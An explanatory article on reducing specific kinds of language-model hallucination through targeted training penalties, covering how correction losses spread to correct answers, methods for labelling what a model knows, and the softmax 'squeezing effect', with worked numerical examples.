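# Penalising specific kinds of hallucination in language models without damaging what they know

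## Hallucination, correction training and the problem of side effects

Language models sometimes present false or unsupported statements as true, which researchers call hallucination. Developers can train a model to do this less often, but the same training can also make it give fewer correct answers, leave out detail or comply with dangerous requests. Researchers are increasingly trying to limit these side effects by targeting one kind of error at a time.

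Suppose a user gives a model a company's accounts and asks about the year. The model's long answer is correct except for the claim that total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024, a figure with no basis in the accounts. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this claim as its example of an error confined to a few characters. In a common form of training, a second model checks the answer, finds the error and gives the whole answer a score of zero. Training then makes the whole answer less likely, including the correct sentences.

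Li and colleagues measured this imbalance on FinLLM-Eval, a set of financial questions with reference documents. Errors made up 2.77% of the text on average in answers from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. But when the model answered each question eight times, 94.7% of the groups of eight contained at least one answer with an error. In an answer of 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), about 11 would be wrong, and a penalty on the whole answer would also fall on the other 389. Larger models err less often on the same test. Claude Opus 4.8 gave error-free answers to 96.8% of the questions, compared with 34.6% for Qwen3-8B before any correction.

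### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that the model presents as true. The two errors need different checks. A factual error conflicts with facts about the world. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. An unsupported statement has no basis in a document the user supplied, even if it is true. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the regulator rejected the vaccine contradicts the article. A summary that adds a remark about China testing a COVID-19 vaccine doesn't contradict the article but isn't supported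 by it.

Some researchers would exclude factual errors from the definition of hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares an output only with the model's training data and the text it is given. A model whose training data end in September 2023 may answer that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. The answer is out of date but agrees with the training data, so *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination. If a supplied document places the 2024 Games in Cape Town and the model, asked what the document says, answers Paris, that does count, although the Games did take place in Paris. Bang and colleagues argue that judging factual truth needs an outside arbiter, and that the two problems need different remedies, because a model that declines to answer avoids inventing things but gains no knowledge. Their definition is hard to apply in practice because outsiders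 can rarely search a model's training data. They build their own test questions from Wikipedia, on the assumption that most advanced models were trained on it.

The broader usage remains common. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, apply the term to anything factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated without a reliable basis. By that definition, the Tokyo and Paris answers are both hallucinations, but they need different corrections, because a penalty on "Tokyo" pushes the model away from something it learned correctly without giving it newer information.

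Hallucinations come in recognisable kinds, called hallucination modes, each with its own trigger or cause. Examples include describing a term that does not exist and recommending a software package that nobody has written. Only some confident errors disappear when the user rephrases the question. A targeted penalty is a training signal meant to make one mode less likely without changing other behaviour. Side effects are unintended changes that the correction causes in the model's behaviour or knowledge.

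### How training moves probability

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and a sampling procedure picks one. The probability of a whole response $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$ is the product of the steps:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\cdot\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots\pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

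Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, which is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses. The probabilities at each step sum to one, so a penalty that makes "11.4%" less likely must make something else more likely. The penalty alone does not determine whether that is the correct figure, a different invented figure or the opening of "I don't know".

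Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, adjusts the weights until the model assigns high probability to a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this objective leads to errors even if the text contains none. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the resulting model is expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Correction therefore happens mostly in later stages.

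Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues with the same kind of loss, now on example answers that developers have chosen:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In the formula, $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before token $t$. Lowering this loss raises the probability of the tokens in the examples. The formula has no term for bad answers, which lose probability only because the good ones gain it.

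Preference training does include the bad answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each prompt comes with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ scales the comparison. Only the difference between the two terms matters. The loss can fall while both responses become less likely, provided that the rejected one drops further.

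In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and a scoring procedure rewards them. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) draws a group of answers to the same prompt, gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$, and turns the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

A positive advantage encourages an answer and a negative one discourages it. For example, eight answers might each receive a reward of 1 if free of errors and 0 otherwise. If seven are clean and one contains the invented revenue figure, each clean answer gets an advantage of about +0.38 and the faulty one gets about −2.65. Standard GRPO applies that −2.65 to every token of the faulty answer. If all eight answers contain an error, their rewards are identical and the group provides no training signal. GRPO also clips each update to limit how far a single step tends to move a token's probability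 from its previous value.

Developers can add to any of these methods a penalty for moving away from an older copy of the model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which at one token position is

$$\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{old}}(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)}$$

with the sum running over the vocabulary. (Some methods swap the two distributions.) The value is zero when nothing has changed. If the old model gave two candidate tokens 90% and 10%, and the new one gives them 60% and 40%, it is about 0.23. The training loss becomes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\text{KL}$, where a large $\lambda$ holds the model still everywhere, including at the error, and a small one restrains very little.

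Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the form of the change to the weights. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ is small and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, rank 16 reduces the number of trained parameters from 16.8 million to 131,072. Training therefore takes fewer computing resources, but the added product still changes the layer's output for nearly every input.

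### Why a correction reaches other answers

A network processes every prompt with the same matrices, and similar subjects produce similar internal activations, so an update that changes the answer about one subject also shifts the answers about similar ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested this by teaching a small model, Qwen 2.5-1.5B, which countries invented places were in. Some places had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. They then checked held-out known facts, which the model had answered reliably before training and which were left out of the training data. After 10,000 new facts, accuracy on the known facts fell by 10.3 percentage points with the name-like places and by 2.1 points with the identifiers, although the model learned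 the new facts fully in both cases.

General habits may spread as well. The post *follow up experiments on preventative steering* proposes that a model trained on unfamiliar facts can adapt narrowly, by storing those facts, or broadly, by becoming more likely to state things it is uncertain about. The experiment with invented places counts against broad adaptation as the main cause of forgetting, since the random identifiers were just as unfamiliar and did much less harm. It does not rule out broad adaptation, because a test of known facts cannot show whether a model has become more likely to invent answers to questions it could never answer.

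Truthfulness and refusal also depend on some of the same model components. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) disabled Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attention heads, which move information between token positions, one at a time. Some of the heads that contributed most to false answers also helped the model refuse harmful requests. A correction that weakens such a head to reduce false answers can therefore also weaken refusal.

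### Four kinds of damage

"Damage" can mean four different things, and a method that avoids one may cause another.

Correction training may make a model lose facts it already knew. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions that it could already answer and 8,000 that it could not. Accuracy on held-out known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new answers. When they left out the unfamiliar questions, accuracy stayed near 96%. A KL penalty towards an earlier copy of the model cut the fall to about 2 points, whereas LoRA, at the ranks they tried, ended with accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. Their training taught new facts and did not penalise errors, so these results do not measure how much a targeted penalty would damage known facts. They are relevant to any correction whose example answers contain facts that the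 model did not have.

A model trained to avoid hallucination may become less willing to answer. Declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", is called abstention, and Kalai and colleagues note that a model which always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. Smaller losses of willingness are easy to misread. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026), in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, used LoRA to fine-tune models on questions about non-existent terms, with example answers that admit the term is unknown. They compared each run with a control run on general instruction data. On questions about real terms, explicit admissions of ignorance rose by a median of 0.10% to 1.84%, depending on the model. Responses that said nothing about the terms fell by more, and substantive answers became slightly more frequent. Counting only explicit admissions of ignorance would have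 suggested that the models had become less willing to answer, when overall they had become slightly more willing.

A third possibility is that the model keeps answering but includes less in each answer. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by GRPO with a reward of 1 for an answer free of hallucination and 0 for any other. On FinLLM-Eval the share of error-free answers rose from 34.6% to 90.2%, but only 39.1% of answers still contained at least as many factual claims as the original model's. This is a strict measure of how much useful content an answer retains, because an answer that drops one false claim and changes nothing else counts as a loss. Still, part of the loss was avoidable, since their own method, which penalises only the erroneous tokens and rewards correct ones, produced 92.5% error-free answers and kept the number of claims from falling in 57.9% of cases.

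Unrelated skills or safety may suffer too. In the experiments on non-existent terms, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by a median of 0.26% to 0.35%. Safety scores fell by 0.46% to 2.29%, and the decline was statistically significant only for models without earlier instruction training. Mahmoud and colleagues found a much larger loss of safety. They identified a direction in the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct associated with false answers, and pushed the model away from it with increasing force. At a mild setting, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 14.4% to 15.6%, and the success rate of harmful requests from the AdvBench collection rose from 0.8% to 2.2%. The two figures reached 20.2% and 27.9% at a middle setting, and 26.1% and 74.8% at the strongest. About nine tenths of the gain in accuracy therefore came beyond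 the mild setting, as did nearly all of the loss of safety. They applied this push while the model was running, and a training penalty may not have the same effect.

### The correction as a constrained problem

A single combined score can conceal this kind of exchange. Li and colleagues multiply the share of error-free answers by the share that kept their claims. For the GRPO run on FinLLM-Eval the product is 35.3, against 34.6 for the original model, which looks like almost no change and in fact combines a large gain with a large loss. It is clearer to keep the quantities apart. Let $h_m(\theta)$ be the rate of hallucination mode $m$, and let $D_k(\theta)$ be scores for what the model should keep: known facts, willingness to answer, detail, and other skills and safety. Starting from weights $\theta_0$, the task is

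$$\min_\theta\; h_m(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_k(\theta_0) - D_k(\theta) \le \varepsilon_k \;\text{ for every } k$$

Each tolerance $\varepsilon_k$ is the largest loss on measure $k$ that the developer will accept, and it is most meaningful when set before training. Without the constraints, a model that always abstains would be a perfect solution.

Whether a developer should adopt a correction method can depend on how much loss they will tolerate elsewhere. For the base version of Gemma3-4B, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel report a median gain of 24.95% over the control runs on questions about non-existent terms, with losses of 0.35% on MMLU and 2.29% on safety. If the control runs are a fair substitute for the starting model, a developer who accepts losses of up to 3% would keep this correction, while one who accepts only 1% would reject it because of the safety loss.

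No published method has been shown to remove one mode of hallucination without side effects. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2026) targets only invented software packages and describes its approach as surgical, but it still calls hallucination an open challenge for deployed models.

A method can intervene at six points. It can narrow the label so that only the chosen kind of error counts, restrict the penalty to the tokens that contain the error, or use training examples that differ from good behaviour in little besides that error. Some methods take the reward from an internal signal, such as the output of a probe, a small classifier that reads a property like likely falsehood from the model's activations. Others update only chosen weights, or use a KL penalty to keep the model close to its old version. The label comes first, because penalising a correct statement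 trains the model to avoid that statement, however precise the rest of the method is.

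## Separating one kind of hallucination from another

A targeted penalty can be no more precise than the label that selects its examples. Suppose a developer wants a model to abstain on questions whose answers it never learned, and collects 1,000 questions that the model answered wrongly. If the model would have answered 200 of them correctly with a different wording, the training also teaches it to decline 200 questions that it could sometimes answer, because the loss treats all 1,000 the same way.

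### Errors that rewording corrects

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sort errors by whether any rewording of the question brings out the correct answer. They call this a re-elicitation test. It starts from an original prompt $c_0$ and a finite set of test conditions $\mathcal{V}(Q)$ for the question $Q$. Each condition combines a paraphrase, an instruction such as a request for a short answer, and a sampling setting. The paraphrases must keep the meaning and add no hints. If the model answers $c_0$ correctly, there is no error to label. Otherwise the question receives exactly one of three labels, where $r(c)$ is the response under condition $c$ and $\text{unc}$ marks a response that admits doubt:

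$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Semantic illusion:}\quad & \exists c:\ \text{correct}(r(c)) = 1\\
\text{Expressed uncertainty:}\quad & \forall c:\ \text{correct}(r(c)) = 0\ \text{ and }\ \exists c:\ \text{unc}(r(c)) = 1\\
\text{Confabulation:}\quad & \forall c:\ \text{correct}(r(c)) = 0\ \text{ and }\ \text{unc}(r(c)) = 0
\end{aligned}$$

Here $c$ ranges over the original prompt and every test condition. If the model answers correctly under any of these, the error is a semantic illusion. The name comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although they know it was Noah. If the model never answers correctly but says "I don't know" or "I am not sure, but maybe" at least once, the label is expressed uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues do not count as hallucination. If it answers wrongly in every case without expressing doubt,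 the error is a confabulation.

Labelling whole questions rather than individual answers creates a problem for training. A model may answer the original prompt with a falsehood, without hedging, and say "I don't know" only in response to the seventh paraphrase. The question then counts as expressed uncertainty, even though the user who typed the original prompt received a hallucination. A developer who excludes such questions from the training set leaves those falsehoods uncorrected.

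Kim and colleagues applied the test to the open models Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using short factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They combined 30 paraphrases, three instructions and five sampling settings, giving 450 conditions per question. When they drew smaller sets from the 30 paraphrases, they found that about ten were enough for stable labels. Agreement with the labels from the full set reached a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They recommend ten paraphrases with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, or with sampling close to it. Because the smaller sets came from the same 30 paraphrases, the kappa value doesn't measure whether another 30 would have recovered more answers.

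For that reason, Kim and colleagues call the labels diagnostics relative to the chosen conditions, not fixed properties of the model. Adding conditions can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, because new conditions can't undo a correct answer already observed. The confabulation rate is therefore an upper bound, sometimes a loose one, on how often the answer is out of reach. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered correctly on 17% of the 30 paraphrases (about five) and Llama on 13% (about four). Ten of those paraphrases drawn at random would include none of the correct answers in roughly 11% of draws for Gemma and 18% for Llama.

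The instructions matter even more. With ten paraphrases and the three plain instructions, 36% of errors were confabulations, 62% were semantic illusions and 2% were expressed uncertainty. Adding a fourth instruction that invited the same models to say "I don't know" changed the shares to 4%, 64% and 32%. A developer collecting confabulations for abstention training would find nine times as many with three instructions as with four.

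Lucky guesses cause the opposite mistake. If a model that doesn't know the answer has a 1% chance of guessing it on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, 450 attempts will produce a correct answer about 99% of the time. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases did not, on average, raise the probability of the correct answer, which suggests that the paraphrases didn't contain hints but doesn't rule out lucky guesses. Requiring correct answers on several paraphrases would be a stricter test.

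### How correctable each type is

Kim and colleagues then re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The methods saw only the original question, never the paraphrases or labels. Seven of them rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty. Of the errors that these seven flagged, they corrected the following shares on average:

| Instructions used for labelling | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
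|---|---|---|---|
| Three plain instructions | 29.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| With an invitation to say "I don't know" | 30.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations, while methods that act only during or after generation corrected almost none. Even with outside knowledge, confabulations were harder to correct than semantic illusions. Most of the 14 methods change how the model generates an answer or check the answer afterwards, so these percentages indicate how correctable an error is but do not predict the effect of a training penalty.

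The result may be partly circular, since a confabulation is by definition an error that changing the prompt fails to fix. Kim and colleagues reply that the gap also appears for methods that use no paraphrasing, such as those that work on internal activations. This only partly answers the objection, because the model already gives the correct answer to a semantic illusion some of the time, so almost any disturbance of its output has a chance of producing that answer.

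The detection results matter more directly for training, because developers may use a detector's score as a penalty. The seven uncertainty-based methods gave their highest average hallucination score, 0.61, to expressed uncertainty, compared with 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions. A penalty based on such a score would be largest on questions where the model sometimes admits doubt, even though developers want it to admit doubt when it lacks the knowledge. The scores varied considerably between methods, and Kim and colleagues did not train on them. When the model was invited to say "I don't know", the same methods missed 50.4% of the remaining confabulations, compared with 35.9% of the semantic illusions. Methods that use the model's internal states detected confabulations better than methods that use its output text.

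Confusion between hallucination and uncertainty is widespread. Only 35% of the 91 papers that Kim and colleagues audited define hallucination as a confident error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate the two, though just four had done so in their own work.

### Grading knowledge and certainty

Another approach begins with a fact and measures how reliably the model produces it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, call their procedure SLiCK, for sampling-based categorisation of knowledge. They put each question to the base version of Google's PaLM 2-S together with four solved examples of the same type. A question about where one place is located, for instance, follows four answered questions about the locations of others. They repeat this with ten different sets of examples. Each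 set yields one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at temperature 0.5, a moderate degree of randomness, which makes 170 answers per question. The share of correct answers determines the category:

| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example question and correct answer | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always correct | Any | Who founded Science of Mind? Ernest Holmes | 24% |
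| MaybeKnown | Sometimes correct | Any | What is the capital of Toledo District? Punta Gorda | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never correct | Sometimes correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? Journalist | 17% |
| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | Where is Benedict located? Hubbard County | 36% |

There is no outside record of what a model knows, so Gekhman and colleagues tested their categories indirectly. They fine-tuned the model on other facts and then asked it the questions they had marked Unknown. It answered at most 3.2% of them correctly. When they used fewer than ten sets of examples for the labelling, accuracy on the Unknown questions was higher, so they had mislabelled more known facts as Unknown.

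Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, add a second axis, the model's certainty in its wrong answer. They also require more evidence to classify an answer as known and less to classify it as unknown. The model answers each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times by sampling. They classify the answer as known if all six responses are correct and as unknown if none are, and they set aside the few questions in between. They then ask the known questions again under altered prompts. Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but it answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt opened with an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate. Between 4% and 14% of known questions produced such errors, depending on the model, the question set and the prompt.

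To measure certainty, Simhi and colleagues used the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the runner-up, or semantic entropy, which measures how much a set of sampled answers varies in meaning. They set a threshold for each measure at the point that best separates correct answers from wrong ones. The two axes give four kinds of error:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
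| Knowledge present | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Knowledge absent | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Certainty misalignment made up 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions. A penalty triggered by low certainty would miss all of these errors.

To check the division between known and unknown questions, Simhi and colleagues used steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations to push it towards correct answers. Steering adds no facts, so it should help only where the model already has the knowledge. On TriviaQA it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of the errors on questions marked as unknown. This difference supports the division. The corrections on "unknown" questions suggest that the model knew some of those answers, although lucky guesses could also contribute.

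Labels made for one model do not carry over to another. When Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of models on questions that both could answer, the overlap between their errors was only 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 would mean identical sets. A developer therefore has to relabel the questions for each model, and probably also during a long training run, since each update changes the model.

### Where the methods disagree

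| | Kim and colleagues | Gekhman and colleagues | Simhi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A wrong answer | A fact | A fact, then a wrong answer |
| What changes between attempts | Wording, instruction, sampling | Solved examples, sampling | Sampling, then the prompt |
| Attempts per question | About ten recommended, 450 or more in the full test | 170 | Six, plus the altered prompts |
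| Sign of knowledge | One correct answer | One correct answer, graded by frequency | Six correct answers out of six |
| Sign of confidence | No doubt in the wording | Not measured | Token probabilities or semantic entropy |

The methods differ most on facts that the model rarely gets right. If the correct answer appears once in 160 samples, Gekhman and colleagues classify the fact as WeaklyKnown. Simhi and colleagues use six attempts, so they would miss that answer about 97% of the time and record the knowledge as absent.

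This changes how many errors a developer would try to correct with the model's own knowledge. In the TriviaQA test by Simhi and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gave six correct answers to 66.0% of questions, no correct answer to 30.6%, and a mixture to 3.4%. Among the questions it did not answer reliably, only one in ten produced any correct answer. Kim and colleagues found a correct answer for 62% of errors. The studies used different prompts and question sets, so the two figures do not measure the same quantity. Still, the gap is in the direction one would expect if changing the wording uncovers more than repeating it does.

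Kim and colleagues also define confidence differently from Simhi and colleagues. A model may state "Belmopan" without qualification while giving its first token a probability of only 30%. Kim and colleagues would call the answer confident, because the user sees no doubt. Simhi and colleagues would probably record low certainty and label it "informed hedging", even though the answer contains no hedge. The wording matters more for a penalty meant to protect users, but the probability indicates how far training has to move the model.

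All three methods need a short reference answer, so a long financial report would first have to be split into separate claims. They also don't cover questions with no correct answer, such as those about non-existent terms. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may encode a fact it never outputs, so "absent" means only that the test did not find the fact.

### Matching the correction to the error

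When the correct answer is accessible, training should move probability towards it. When the knowledge is absent, the choice is between teaching the model to abstain and giving it the missing information. No one in these studies trained a penalty sorted in this way, but the fine-tuning experiments of Gekhman and colleagues show what happens when a model trains on correct answers from each category. The table gives accuracy on separate test questions that had been HighlyKnown before training, first at the point of best overall performance and then after 50 passes through the data:

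| Category of the training facts | At the best point | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Training on MaybeKnown facts did little harm, and at the best point it gave 69.9% accuracy on other MaybeKnown questions, against 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown facts. This is the best available evidence for correcting accessible errors by reinforcing the right answer. However, long training on WeaklyKnown facts, which pass a test that requires only one correct answer, lowered accuracy by more than 20 points on facts the model had known well. A label for choosing corrections should therefore record how often the correct answer appears, not only whether it appears.

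Gekhman and colleagues also tried training the model to abstain on Unknown facts. In a training set that was half Known and half Unknown, they replaced the answers to the Unknown questions with "I don't know". At its best point in training, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, whereas the model trained on the original answers answered every question and got 43.0% right. As a share of all test questions, wrong answers fell from 57.0% to about 22%, but correct answers also fell, from 43.0% to about 36%, so some of the new abstentions replaced correct answers.

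Supplying the missing facts avoids that loss but causes the forgetting shown in the last row of the table. Kaplan and colleagues reduced this forgetting with a KL penalty, though their result concerns facts the developer already has. When a model confabulates and nobody has looked up the correct answer, abstention is the only one of the two corrections available.

GRPO that rewards only correct answers gives almost no training signal on confabulations, because every answer in a group is likely to be wrong. A separate reward for abstaining would restore that signal.

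### One question from ten paraphrases to a correction

To illustrate the choice, suppose a developer asks a model "What is the capital of Toledo District?", which is in southern Belize. The model answers "Belmopan", the capital of Belize, but the correct answer is Punta Gorda. The developer then tries ten paraphrases of the question with greedy decoding. The model's answers here are invented for illustration.

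| | Paraphrase | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name the capital of Toledo District. | Belmopan |
| 2 | What is Toledo District's capital? | Belmopan |
| 3 | Toledo District has what capital? | Belmopan |
| 4 | Which place is the capital of Toledo District? | Punta Gorda |
| 5 | Identify the capital of Toledo District. | Belmopan |
| 6 | Can you tell me the capital of Toledo District? | Belmopan |
| 7 | The capital of Toledo District is which place? | Punta Gorda |
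| 8 | What is the name of Toledo District's capital? | Belmopan |
| 9 | Which place serves as Toledo District's capital? | Belize City |
| 10 | Please give the capital of Toledo District. | Belmopan |

A paraphrase such as "Which coastal town is the capital of Toledo District?" would not qualify, because it rules out Belmopan, which is inland. Two of the ten answers are correct, so the error is a semantic illusion. If the developer had stopped after the third paraphrase, they would have labelled the error a confabulation, and abstention training would have suppressed an answer that the model can give.

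With the label settled, the developer can build a DPO pair for the original prompt, with "Punta Gorda" as the preferred response and "Belmopan" as the rejected one. Only two of the ten answers were correct, but they came from greedy decoding, so the fact is closer to MaybeKnown than to WeaklyKnown. If all ten answers had been wrong and none had admitted doubt, the preferred response would have been "I don't know", or "Punta Gorda" together with some protection against forgetting. If one answer had been "I don't know" and the rest wrong, the preferred response would also have been "I don't know", with the advantage that the model already gives that response under one wording.

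Whichever pair the developer chooses, the held-out known facts should include "What is the capital of Belize?", because the training makes the correct answer, "Belmopan", less likely after a very similar prompt.

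## How a penalty spreads beyond the answer it targets

Penalising a language model for answering "Belmopan" when asked for the capital of Toledo District also changes the probability of every other answer to that question, and of answers to similar questions. This happens because of how the model turns its internal scores into probabilities, and the effect is visible in a single training step.

### One penalty step

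The last layer of a language model gives each token a score called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The simplest penalty on token $k$ lowers $\log p_k$ by gradient descent with step size $\eta$. The derivative of $\log p_k$ is $1-p_k$ with respect to the token's own logit and $-p_i$ with respect to any other logit $z_i$. One step therefore changes the logits by

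$$\Delta z_k = -\eta(1-p_k), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\,p_i \quad (i \neq k)$$

The penalty lowers the penalised token's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to the probability its token already had, so the logit of the most likely alternative rises the most.

Suppose the model chooses among four single-token answers to the Toledo question. The second column below gives their initial probabilities, which are invented, and the columns to its right give the probabilities after penalties with $\eta = 1$, a far larger step than real training takes.

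| Answer | Before | One step against "Dangriga" | One step against "Belmopan" | Five steps against "Belmopan" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belmopan (false) | 0.700 | 0.806 | 0.596 | 0.017 |
| Belize City (false) | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.281 | 0.908 |
| Punta Gorda (true) | 0.080 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.064 |
| Dangriga (false) | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.023 | 0.010 |

The step that penalises "Dangriga" changes the logits by +0.70, +0.20, +0.08 and −0.98. Multiplying each probability by $e$ to the power of its change gives 1.410, 0.244, 0.087 and 0.008, and dividing by their sum, 1.748, gives the third column. The probability of "Belmopan", the common false answer, rises by 0.106. Only 0.016 of that comes from "Dangriga", the rare false answer. The rest comes from the other two answers, which were not penalised and one of which is correct.

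The step penalising "Belmopan" frees 0.104 of probability, of which "Belize City" receives 78% and "Punta Gorda", the correct answer, 19%. The runner-up gets most of the freed probability whether or not it is correct. After five steps, the model has replaced one wrong capital with another. "Punta Gorda" rises to 13% in the first three steps, but by then "Belize City" is the most likely answer, and further penalties on "Belmopan" lower the probability of "Punta Gorda" again.

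For a small step, an unpenalised token gains only if

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_k$$

The squares of the starting probabilities sum to 0.537. Penalising "Dangriga" gives a threshold of 0.517, which only "Belmopan" exceeds. Penalising "Belmopan" gives a negative threshold, so all the other answers gain probability. Penalising "Belize City" gives a threshold of 0.337, so it would also lower the probability of the correct answer.

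### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) used the name "squeezing effect" for this pattern, in which penalising an unlikely output shifts probability towards the output that was already most likely. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), shows that in a simplified model that trains only the last layer, the penalised output always loses probability and the most likely of the others always gains it. The effect tends to be stronger when the distribution is already concentrated on a few outputs, as it usually is after pretraining, and when the penalised output was unlikely to begin with. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that several phenomena from this simplified model also appear when researchers fine-tune real language models.

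The effect of a penalty therefore depends on where the bad examples come from. If a developer collects false answers from another model or an old dataset, many of them will be unlikely under the current policy, as "Dangriga" was. Penalising the model's own frequent errors has a milder effect at first, because all the alternatives become more likely. But once the penalty has made an error rare, continuing to apply it lowers the probability of other answers too.

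Ren looked for the effect by training Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with DPO. The training used 5,000 preference pairs about helpful and harmless dialogue or general instructions. For 500 of the prompts, Ren also tracked responses that were not training targets, such as rephrasings and strings of random words. After ten passes of supervised fine-tuning, the switch to DPO made the probability of almost all of these tracked responses fall much faster than before. Even the preferred responses eventually became less likely. The random strings resembled neither the preferred nor the rejected responses, so similarity to a rejected response can't explain their decline.

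To find where the probability had gone, Ren built a sequence from the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred response. This sequence may not be a sensible answer, because the model predicts each token from the preferred response up to that point, not from the tokens already chosen for the sequence. The sequence's probability rose steadily during DPO. This concentration on a few likely tokens fits a known symptom of prolonged DPO, in which a model keeps repeating the same phrase.

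In the simplest case DPO avoids the squeezing, because its push towards the preferred token lowers the other logits by exactly as much as the penalty raises them. If "Punta Gorda" is preferred and "Belmopan" rejected, a step of the same size adds 1 to the logit for "Punta Gorda", subtracts 1 from the logit for "Belmopan" and leaves the others unchanged. The probabilities become 0.371 for "Belmopan", 0.288 for "Belize City", 0.313 for "Punta Gorda" and 0.029 for "Dangriga". The probability of the correct answer nearly quadruples, whereas the penalty alone raised it by a quarter.

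Longer answers lose this protection. If the preferred answer begins "I think" and the rejected one begins "I don't believe", they differ from the second word. After that word, the model computes its probabilities from different preceding text, so the changes no longer cancel. Ren illustrated this with a toy model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the one before it. Training on random sequences as positive examples flattened its predictions. Adding equally long random sequences as negative examples made the predictions more concentrated, even though the two sets were the same size and the steps had equal strength.

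Ren proposes training on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when the penalty begins. With ChatGPT as judge, this model won 47% of comparisons against the standard one before DPO and 69% after four passes of DPO. With Claude as judge, it won 60% after the four passes. For hallucination, the drawback is that this method first teaches the model the falsehoods it is later meant to avoid. Ren raises a similar concern about rejected responses with sensitive content. Sampling the rejected answers from the current model avoids the extra training, but someone then has to check new answers throughout.

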